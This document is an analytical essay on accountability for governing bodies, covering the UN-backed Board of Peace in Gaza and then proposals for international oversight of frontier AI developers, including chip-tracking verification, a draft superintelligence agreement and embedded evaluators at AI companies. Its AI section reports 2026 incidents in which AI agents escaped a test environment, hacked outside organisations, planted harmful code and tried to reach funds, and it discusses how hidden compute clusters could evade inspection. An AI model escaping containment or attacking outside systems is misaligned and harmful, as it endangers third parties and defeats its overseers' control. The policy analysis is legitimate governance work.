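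The two arrangements also ended differently. The Panel closed in June 2016, leaving more than 400 families of missing or murdered people with nowhere else to take their complaints against UNMIK. The audit board continued until 2011, but the foreign ruler it had been set up to watch left after the board's first seven months. From then on, the board checked the accounts of Iraq's own governments.

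## The Board of Peace in Gaza: a governing body that reports on itself

In November 2025, the UN Security Council backed a new governing body for Gaza, the Board of Peace. The Council's only regular check on the Board is a report that the Board itself writes every six months. The Council did not require the Board to let outside accountants examine its spending, as the occupying powers in Iraq had to do with the oil money they spent.

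The Board grew out of US President Donald Trump's plan to end the war that followed the Hamas-led attacks of October 2023. Those attacks killed around 1,200 people in Israel. By November 2026 Israel's assault had killed 74,000 Palestinians, according to the Reuters report *Trump's Board of Peace faults Israel and Hamas* (Cornwell, 2026). A ceasefire began in October 2025.

### What Resolution 2803 authorised

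The Security Council adopted the resolution on 17 November 2025 by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2803* (2025) includes Trump's 20-point plan as an annex. Its main provisions are:

- The Board of Peace, with Trump as chairman, is a "transitional administration" that sets the framework for rebuilding Gaza and coordinates the money.
- A committee of Palestinian experts runs daily services under the Board's supervision.
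- An International Stabilization Force, under the Board's strategic guidance, may use "all necessary measures" to demilitarise Gaza, protect civilians and support a new police force.
- The authority of the Board and the force ends on 31 December 2027 unless the Council acts.
- The Board sends the Council a written progress report every six months.

The Center for Israel Education reads this as essentially a trusteeship. The Palestinian Authority, which administers parts of the West Bank, is supposed to take over Gaza once it has "satisfactorily completed" a reform programme. The resolution does not name anyone to judge whether it has. Israel's army is to withdraw on a schedule it sets jointly with the force, the United States and the ceasefire's other guarantors (Egypt, Qatar and Türkiye). No Palestinian body has a say in it.

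The end date gives the Council some power over the Board. The United States can veto any attempt to remove the Board early, but China, Russia, Britain or France can veto an extension. In Kosovo, the UN mission's authority continued until the Council decided otherwise, so a single veto could keep it in place. But letting the Board's authority lapse could leave Gaza to whoever controlled the territory at the time.

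### Who holds power in Gaza

The Board had authority from the Council but controlled almost no territory. In November 2026 Israel occupied two-thirds of Gaza, most of it razed and emptied of people. More than two million Palestinians lived in the remaining third, which Hamas controlled.

The Palestinian committee first met in Cairo in January 2026 under its chief commissioner, Ali Shaath. In August the International Crisis Group's *Hollow Promises* (2026) noted that the committee's commissioners had still not entered Gaza. On 29 November Israel's security cabinet agreed to let the stabilisation force deploy inside Gaza but did not approve entry for the committee or the new police, according to The Times of Israel's *Top Board of Peace envoy* (2026). A small number of the force's troops were working from a base near an Israeli border crossing.

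The Board therefore governed mainly in name. Israel decided where to strike and what could cross the border, and Hamas policed and taxed the people in its area. The resolution requires neither to report to the Council.

### Hamas in May, both sides in November

The American ambassador to the UN sent the Council the Board of Peace's first report, *Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2026), dated 15 May 2026. The Board called Hamas's refusal to disarm and give up control the "principal obstacle". It acknowledged that ceasefire violations happened almost daily and killed civilians, but did not say who committed them or how many people had died. It was more exact about its achievements, such as the return of the last hostages and the delivery of nearly 300,000 tonnes of aid. It thanked the United States for "visionary leadership" and Israel for "continued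 cooperation". Israel is one of the Board's 28 member states, and no Palestinian body is a member.

Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2026), published before the Council discussed the report, cites the Gaza Health Ministry's count of at least 856 Palestinians killed by Israeli attacks since the ceasefire.

The second report reached the Council on 17 November. The Associated Press obtained a copy, and its account appears in ETV Bharat's *Board Of Peace Delivers Bleak Report On Gaza, Warning Of Ceasefire Collapse* (2026). The Board still criticised Hamas but now held Israel responsible for several of the main delays.

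| Subject | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main problem | Hamas's refusal to disarm | The distance between what the parties agreed and what they were doing |
| Ceasefire violations | Near-daily, with no party named | Israeli strikes and continued Hamas activity |
| Committee and police | Unable to enter areas under Hamas's control | Waiting for Israeli decisions |
| Aid | Large increase, with Hamas's armed presence hindering recovery | Israeli restrictions on supplies, funding shortfalls and Hamas's taxes on goods |

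Events explain much of the change. On 30 July Hamas accepted the Board's road map for giving up its weapons in stages while Israeli troops withdrew, and Israel rejected it. But strikes and restrictions on aid were already a problem in May, as Nickolay Mladenov, the Board's high representative for Gaza, told the Council on 21 May, six days after the date of the written report. According to the United Nations' *Ceasefire, 'Far from Perfect', Remains Basis for Gaza Recovery* (2026), he said that Israeli restrictions and aid delays were affecting whether Palestinians believed the war was over. The Board evidently knew of criticisms that it had left out of its report.

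The Times of Israel's *Board of Peace delivers bleak update to Security Council* reports that the Board largely avoided challenging Israel before Israel's election on 27 October, because it expected the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to resist pressure during a campaign. Mladenov did tell the Council on 26 August that Israel's policy on shelter was "not acceptable", according to JNS's *Israel and Hamas share blame for breakdown in peace process* (2026). Waiting for an election can be sensible for a mediator, who needs both sides to keep talking. But the Council also relies on the Board for regular reports on whether the parties are keeping their commitments, and people in tents needed the Council to hear about the restrictions before winter.

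### What the Board reports about itself

The May report contains little to help readers judge the Board's own work. It lists appointments, meetings and ceremonies, but no contracts, disagreements among members or mistakes. The Crisis Group, by contrast, calls the Board dysfunctional and blames it for muddled decision-making and neglecting humanitarian priorities. The Associated Press and Reuters quoted the November report's criticism of Israel, Hamas and the funding shortfalls, but no criticism of the Board.

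The Board told the Council in May that donors had pledged $17 billion. It described its bank relationships, annual budgets and internal controls, which the World Bank had helped to develop, but did not say how much money it had received or spent. The resolution had called for a trust fund "governed by donors". The Board set up a fund with the World Bank as "limited trustee", but the Board and the Palestinian committee retain strategic direction of the money. All eight founding donors are members of the Board, so they may still have a say in how the fund spends it.

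Outsiders have had to piece together the rest:

- In June a person familiar with the reluctance of Arab governments to contribute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Board had "no money".
- In July a Board official put donations from other countries at about $300 million, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, although only Bahrain and Morocco had publicly acknowledged giving any.
- On 30 November the Board announced that it had collected $280 million, less than 2 per cent of the pledges.

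The November figure is lower than the July one. The two may count different things, or the official may have rounded up, but without published accounts outsiders cannot tell. The Board says it has collected little because it calls in money only when it needs it. Yet Arab News' *Collapse of Gaza ceasefire would leave no peace plan to return to* reports that Mladenov used the same briefing to urge governments to pay what they had pledged. The committee's plan for its first six months of recovery work would cost about $2.45 billion, almost nine times what the Board had collected.

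### Objections and replies

On 21 May the heads of three major humanitarian organisations told reporters that the first report did not portray conditions in Gaza honestly. One of them, Jeremy Konyndyk of Refugees International, said that even the "easiest parts" of the peace plan, such as full access for aid, had not happened (KSAT, carrying an Associated Press report). A director of the Palestine Red Crescent Society told the Council that Israeli restrictions had left 12 of its ambulances stuck in the West Bank.

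The disagreement is partly about what to measure. The Board compared aid with its level before the ceasefire and found that deliveries by the UN and its partners had risen by more than 70 per cent, while the aid organisations compared it with what people needed. Aid could rise that much from a very low level and still be inadequate, and the Board itself listed shortages of water, medicine and shelter. The Board's omission of Israel's part in those shortages is harder to defend. *The Peace Board*, an analysis by the ACRPS, an Arab research centre in Doha, objects that the Board attributed no ceasefire breaches to Israel. Russia's representative similarly told the Council that a reader might think Hamas alone was to blame.

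Hamas also complained that the May report ignored Israel's violations. Israel's deputy ambassador, Jonathan Miller, replied to its critics that Hamas was using negotiations to rebuild its weapons stocks, and he called the group "a terrorist army preserving its capacity for the next war". The Palestinian ambassador, Riyad Mansour, did not directly address Hamas's disarmament. He asked all parties to keep their commitments and said the only path was "compliance or enforcement".

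Neither armed party accepted Mladenov's criticism in November. Netanyahu said Israel's army operated in Gaza only for Israel's security. His defence minister had already ruled out withdrawal until Hamas was dismantled. Khalil al-Hayya, a Hamas leader, said his movement would continue "the project of jihad", which made its promise to disarm less believable. Israel's doubts about the road map therefore had some basis, but they did not explain why Israel would restrict tents or keep out an unarmed committee.

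### The missing checks

The League's Commission wrote the questionnaire that colonial rulers had to follow, whereas the Board can choose which subjects its reports cover. So in May it could give the tonnage of aid and leave out the number of deaths. A fixed questionnaire would have made that omission obvious.

Unlike the Trusteeship Council, which sent visiting missions, the Council also has no inspectors of its own in Gaza. Trump's plan provides for independent monitors, but their job is to verify that armed groups have given up their weapons. The stabilisation force, which is supposed to help monitor the ceasefire, works under an American commander and the Board's guidance. On 30 November Mladenov wrote that no party could credibly claim "that compliance cannot be measured" (JNS's *Board of Peace envoy* (2026)). That may be true of Israel and Hamas, but the resolution sets no similar targets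 for the Board.

People in Gaza have no formal way to complain to the Council about the Board, the committee or the force. The resolution also allows participating states to arrange immunities for the force's personnel, so local courts may not be able to hear complaints about soldiers either. The Council sometimes invites aid workers to speak, but only as guests, while the United States, whose president chairs the Board, has a permanent seat and can answer them. In August the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, publicly criticised one of these speakers, Athena Rayburn of the Association of International Development Agencies, because she had faulted the Board's framework without mentioning Hamas's violence against Palestinians.

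Council members can question Mladenov as the League's Commission questioned a ruler's representative. In May, France pressed the Board for a reconstruction timetable. But Council members had no separate accounts, inspection reports or petitions to check Mladenov's answers against. On 30 November, he spoke to them by video from Washington and later joined other Board officials in briefing Trump at the White House.

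The donors have some power over the Board because they can withhold money. The person who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer in June said Arab governments were reluctant to pay while a lasting peace and a credible path to a Palestinian state remained in doubt. Their reluctance puts pressure on the Board but also delays shelter and clean water for the people the Board is supposed to serve.

### Would stricter supervision have helped?

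The main argument for light supervision in 2025 was speed. Waltz told the Council that "a vote against this resolution is a vote to return to war", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza* (2025). Panama's representative said the perfect was the enemy of the good. Detailed terms would have taken time to negotiate, and Russia had a rival draft (TRT World, *UN Security Council passes US draft resolution on Gaza peace plan*, 2025).

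American control also gave the Board influence with Israel that a neutral UN mission would probably have lacked. Israel approved the force's deployment twelve days after the Board's critical November report, and had recently allowed in more shelter materials and authorised sanitation repairs. The Israeli election was over by then, so the report may not have been the cause. But a president who had to accept UN inspectors and auditors might have run the plan without the UN, in which case the Council would have received no reports.

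China abstained because the text was "vague and unclear" about the structure, membership and terms of reference of the Board and the force. It also complained that the United States had rushed the Council. Slovenia voted in favour but asked for clear terms of reference. Russia warned that the resolution could become a "fig leaf" for American and Israeli experiments in Palestinian territory.

The need for speed could justify adopting the resolution without an audit system, but it does not justify the lack of one a year later. The Board and the Council could have negotiated one while the ceasefire was in force. In Iraq, the fund similarly operated for months before its auditors started work.

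Closer supervision of the Board would probably not have broken the deadlock, though. J Street (2026), an American lobby group that favours a two-state solution, concluded in July that both Israel and Hamas seemed to prefer the status quo to meaningful concessions. Auditors would have more to examine once the committee entered Gaza and began to award contracts. The donors can prepare for this without a Security Council vote by demanding independent audits before they pay the rest of the $17 billion.

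## Proposals for an international body to oversee AI developers

The Board of Peace must report to the Security Council every six months, but no worldwide body can demand such reports from frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. There are only a few of these developers, mostly in the United States and China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States accounts for roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China for roughly 15 per cent.

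The weaker party is the public, especially in countries that do not train advanced AI models. The comparison with colonial rule is loose, because an AI company does not police or tax the public, and many people choose to use its products. But people in Kenya share the risk that a company in California will lose control of a model, and they cannot vote out the government that regulates the company.

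Several incidents in 2026 made that risk more concrete. In July OpenAI said that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In one incident, a model planted harmful code in a software repository and made an unauthorised attempt to reach funds. The damage seems to have been limited, but the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* warns that the same skills could enable worse attacks.

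### The calls of September and October 2026

On 21 September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a joint statement. By the next day it had signatories from 21 countries and the European Commission. The text, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes separate requests of companies, governments and the UN:

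- Companies should test models before deployment and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The statement binds nobody, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. But Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's G20 presidency, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The signatories did not ask for a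 slowdown, although the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for one days earlier.

The 21 countries asked the UN to explore setting up an institution, which was much less than campaigners had wanted. A year earlier, in September 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, had asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026 (Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*).

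On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a narrower and more practical request. They want an international body to set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents, which would eventually be made public. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that they also want developers to keep frontier models physically disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They consider voluntary commitments inadequate, including those that six companies had just made in an accord with the White House. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has been discussing a technology stability board, according to the Russian-language article *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями*.

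### The bodies that exist

The United Nations has created a scientific panel and a forum for governments. China is building a separate organisation and has begun talks with the United States, the other leading AI power. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that officials from both countries discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September. After their presidents met, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular exchange, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

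| Body | Stage reached | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | First report in July 2026; 40 members with a three-year remit | Publish evidence |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members invited to Geneva in July 2026; second session in New York in May 2027 | Discuss |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries have signed the founding agreement; headquarters planned in Shanghai | Promote cooperation |
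| US–China dialogue | Announced in September 2026 | Discuss risks and pass on news of incidents |

None of these bodies can enter a data centre, legally require a developer to answer questions or punish anyone. The panel's co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise its evidence. Tanner and colleagues note that the Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session. Before the first session, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity as the top priority, while most other groups that submitted views put safety first.

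Governments agree more readily to statements that don't bind them. Representatives of 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a statement on "safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI after a summit in New Delhi (The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*), but it contained no binding commitments. Outsiders' voluntary access to AI models is also easy to cut off. The US government stopped American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety tests, and didn't lift the block until 11 October.

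### The nuclear model

Many proposals borrow from the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began in 1957. A state that has promised not to build nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and facilities to the agency. The agency then checks the accounts, much as an auditor checks the stock in a warehouse. For each plant it calculates

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

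Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg. It should then hold 420 kg. If inspectors measure 417 kg, measurement error might explain the missing 3 kg. A gap of 8 kg would be alarming, because the International Atomic Energy Agency treats that amount as roughly enough for one bomb.

Between visits, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency rely on cameras and seals to show whether anyone has moved nuclear material. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which applies the nuclear precedent to AI in detail, reports that the agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. A state's accounts cannot reveal material that it never declared, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme. Since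 1997 the agency has therefore asked states to accept a protocol that lets inspectors look for undeclared material.

If a state breaks its commitments, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency can report it to the UN Security Council. The board reported Iran in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. But North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is the basis for the agency's inspections, and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

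AI chips, like plutonium, are physical, countable and hard to make. A trained model is a file that can be copied without removing the original, so the theft would not show up in an inventory as missing plutonium would. Inspectors therefore have to control the chips and catch forbidden training before it produces a model.

The nuclear system is also a poor model for AI because it has little power over the leading nuclear states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers, and they accept IAEA inspections only at facilities they choose to offer. The same five can veto any Security Council resolution. An AI agency would have to inspect the countries that lead in AI, including two of those five, the United States and China. The arms treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other are a better precedent. START I, signed in 1991, led to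 hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years.

### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation, published a draft agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The institute expects it to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. The draft is far more detailed than any of the public calls.

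The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. The Council would appoint the head of a technical body, could dismiss that person, and would set and pay the body's budget. The Council's decisions would require consensus, and either country could veto anything the technical body did. In an emergency, the technical body could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The governments under supervision would choose and pay the supervisor, as with the Berlin Act's river commission.

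The main limits concern the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved techniques only |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
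| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an older model | Banned |

The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025 that was trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much training it gets, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

Enforcing the limits depends on finding the chips. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to move into declared facilities every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. This is fairly practical because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and one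 Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest features.

The draft's own assumptions make it possible to estimate how much a hidden cluster could do. An H100 running at half its top speed performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so 16 of them need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Larger clusters are proportionally faster:

| H100 chips | Time to reach the banned level | How hard the cluster is to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
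|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 2 years | Needs no monitoring |
| 100 | About 4 months | Perhaps quite difficult |
| 1,000 | About 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | Just over a day | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy |

The weak point is the range from about 100 to 1,000 chips. A thousand H100s cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, which is little for a government, and could exceed the main limit in under two weeks. One such breach would probably not be a disaster, since Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expected models to be dangerous. But the safety margin would shrink as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, in a little over four years, 16 chips could do in a week what would take them two years today.

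The draft would also restrict research on more efficient training, on spreading training across many small sites and on better AI chips. A division of the technical body would decide which of that work to ban outright, and each state would penalise researchers who broke the rules. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this monitoring feasible. Research on specific uses, such as diagnosing disease, would stay legal.

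Chips in declared facilities could keep running existing models. Inspectors could check that nobody was using the chips to train new models by watching in person, measuring power use, or rerunning a sample of the declared work and comparing the results. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not be sure what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Military and intelligence sites could get less intrusive checks, which might make governments more willing to sign the agreement but would also give them an obvious place to cheat.

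In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think that running existing models could bring superintelligence much closer. They also warned that the longer governments wait, the harder it becomes to supervise what models do after training. The break-ins of 2026 support that warning, because the models involved could already attack outside systems and a ban on larger training runs would not have made them safe.

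Penalties for states that refused to join or broke the rules would begin with diplomacy, export bans and sanctions, and could end with action to "disrupt, slow, or impede" their AI projects. If a member persisted in a violation, others could disable its chips, which would be easier with the chips in a few known places. The draft includes a disputes procedure to avoid disabling chips unnecessarily. It also tries to reduce the risk that a state would join, build chip factories and then leave, as North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council would have to approve every sale of chip-making equipment after weighing the risk of withdrawal, and it could cap chip production.

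### A joint project and a market test

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that democratic governments build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together instead of stopping its development. AGI here means an AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought, a research organisation, describes the note as work in progress.

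The founders would be the United States and eight allies, including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project and would need its permission for any training above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the draft agreement. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all nine founders could shut the centres down with a kill switch. If the technology allowed, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would be needed to unlock it.

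The United States would get 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other founders would share 15 per cent, so the nine founders together would have just over two-thirds of the votes. Companies could buy up to 23 per cent of the shares but could not vote. If they bought the full 23 per cent and the treaty counted only the shares that governments held, the American share of the votes would rise to 52/77, or 67.5 per cent. Only the need for two-thirds of the founders to agree would then prevent the United States from making major decisions alone, and the draft treaty at the end of Forethought's note omits that requirement.

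Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union to admit AI products to their combined markets only if the developer has passed safety tests and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). The plan needs neither American nor Chinese consent. The same countries could share laboratories and incident reports, and agree on a common position before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. More than 30 political leaders had already endorsed the call for an international agency.

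| | Draft agreement | Joint project | Market access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Stops | Moves into one project | Continues |
| Consent it cannot do without | United States and China | United States | Importing countries |
| Main penalty | Loss of chips, sanctions, disruption | Exclusion from AI trade, kill switches | Loss of sales |

### Why the leading states would join, and who could punish them

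Scher and colleagues rely mainly on fear of extinction to persuade states to join. They argue that no government would accept even a 10 per cent chance of extinction once it understood the risk, though they concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025. Smaller states would have a more practical reason to join, because the draft agreement would deny AI chips to countries outside it.

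Forethought's proposal would offer the United States money, foreign talent, a secure supply of chips and control of most decisions. American allies could also threaten to withhold equipment or close their markets. The author admits that such threats look unlikely today. They would become more believable if governments thought AI was about to improve itself very rapidly, but the author thinks American leaders are less likely to come to believe this.

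The gain from cheating would be military and economic dominance, so the penalty needed to deter it would have to be enormous. The Security Council could not impose such a penalty on the United States or China, since each has a veto. The Executive Council in the draft agreement could not either, because it needs consensus. This could also block inspections. Under Article III of the draft, the Executive Council approves challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites, so as worded, a visit to an American site could need American consent. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it.

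In practice the United States and China would have to deter each other. Each would keep its own spies and satellites and could resume its AI programme if the other cheated. That threat may be credible, and similar threats supported the Soviet–American treaties. But carrying it out would endanger everyone else by restarting the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

The market plan's penalty is smaller but easier to impose, because a country can refuse to buy a product without sending out inspectors. Each government would still be tempted to admit a useful model that its partners had rejected, and the United States might retaliate against the whole group. The plan also works best at the point of sale, but the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing, so importers would have to make a developer's internal safeguards a condition of selling any product.

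### Who could complain

Most of these proposals aim to prevent catastrophe. They do not cover cases such as an AI system unfairly rejecting a job applicant or a company ending its service to a country. A body set up to prevent extinction need not settle such cases, but its own decisions would also hurt people. It could refuse a university permission to train a model, or end a researcher's career.

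None of the proposals gives the public anything like the right of petition that people in a trust territory had. The September statement mentions only reports shared between governments. The scientists' public register would let people read about incidents, but CNA's account mentions no procedure for reporting them. The organisers of the UN's Global Dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, but these were opinions about policy and did not oblige anyone to investigate a grievance.

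The draft agreement provides protected channels for whistleblowers, because an engineer may know about a data centre that satellites cannot detect. These channels are alarms in the earlier sense, but whistleblowers would use them to warn the supervisor about forbidden AI, not to report harm to themselves. Researchers could also ask the technical body to clarify or change the limits on their work. The people with a recognised way to object would therefore mostly be AI experts.

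A note from Forethought proposes giving non-member countries that stop training frontier models a share of the profits and a commitment that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would vote on which countries deserved these benefits. The note gives non-members no way to enforce these promises. It describes no appeal for a country that lost the benefits, and no complaints procedure for individuals.

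### Objections

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the scientists' letter. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and not evidence that AI threatens human existence. The signatories partly agree. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that their letter calls some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". But careless engineering at several companies is a good reason to set containment standards and check that developers follow them. LeCun's argument is stronger against the draft agreement, because only a much larger danger could justify its burdens.

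Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, said the EU's AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had signed the call for an international institution less than three weeks earlier. The Act may well give Europe power over companies that sell there, but it does not provide a body to supervise them on behalf of countries outside the EU, such as Kenya or Singapore.

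The US government objects to international oversight of AI developers. Its AI Action Plan of 2025 said that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" or come under the influence of Chinese companies. In September 2026 President Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. An order he signed in June lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, but rules out compulsory licensing. Part of the American case is reasonable, since limits that only one side obeyed would help the other. Verification would address that concern, and the United States could pursue it in its new dialogue with China without accepting a world agency.

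Other countries may fear that an agency would entrench today's leaders. The draft agreement would give two governments a veto over everyone's AI research, and Forethought's proposal would give one of them a majority. India has refused for decades to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty over a similar concern, because it lets five states keep weapons that it forbids to the rest. Forethought's author concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and "unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only way to get any international control. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology ever built.

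That may be true, but it does not explain why the other governments should have so little say. The Executive Council could invite them to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but they could not vote. On the Trusteeship Council, states that governed no trust territory held half the seats.

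## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

No international body can send inspectors into an AI company, but two American companies have begun to admit private ones. In October 2026 Anthropic gave laptops and office space to six people from METR, the non-profit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators in November. These arrangements are voluntary, and no treaty or foreign government is involved. They matter for international supervision because they test in practice what an inspector can see and publish when the company would rather keep it secret.

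### The pledges of September 2026

Outside evaluators had worked with AI developers for years, mostly from a distance. For a review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR received non-public evidence through internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The League's Commission had worked in much the same way, relying on a report and a representative from the ruling power.

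On 12 September 2026, shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in outside evaluators. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that the evaluators would get desks, badges and access to training and safety procedures. They could publish, without editorial control from Anthropic, their main findings on risks, incidents, company practices and the access they did or did not receive. The heads of xAI and OpenAI, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, expressed support within hours. Altman said OpenAI would also expand outsiders' access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

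Ough suggests that the promise might discourage legislators from regulating the companies. But Amodei had asked for stricter rules in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he wanted mandatory tests by qualified third parties and a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models, much as aviation regulators inspect aircraft before they fly. Anthropic could embed evaluators without waiting for a law, but a company that does so voluntarily can also stop. Ough recalls that OpenAI announced a safety unit called Superalignment in 2023 and dissolved it within a year.

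On 29 September the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would break a public promise without breaking the law.

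### Anthropic's three tiers

The main dispute was over publication. In the week of Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic had since become more open in the talks, a person familiar with them told Reuters, whose report appears in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The scheme that Anthropic announced on 15 October has three tiers:

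| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object in public |
| Third | Nearly what an employee sees | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Its six staff use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developers did not intend. METR's staff have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

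Withholding a model's architecture from evaluators protects valuable designs, but it could also hide a safety problem. Some designs would let a model reason in a form that people cannot read, and safety researchers have urged companies to avoid them. An evaluator who cannot examine a model's design may have to rely on the company's word about whether it allows this.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. If Anthropic made METR remove a figure that METR considered essential to its conclusion and harmless to publish, METR could tell readers that it objected, and they could press Anthropic about it.

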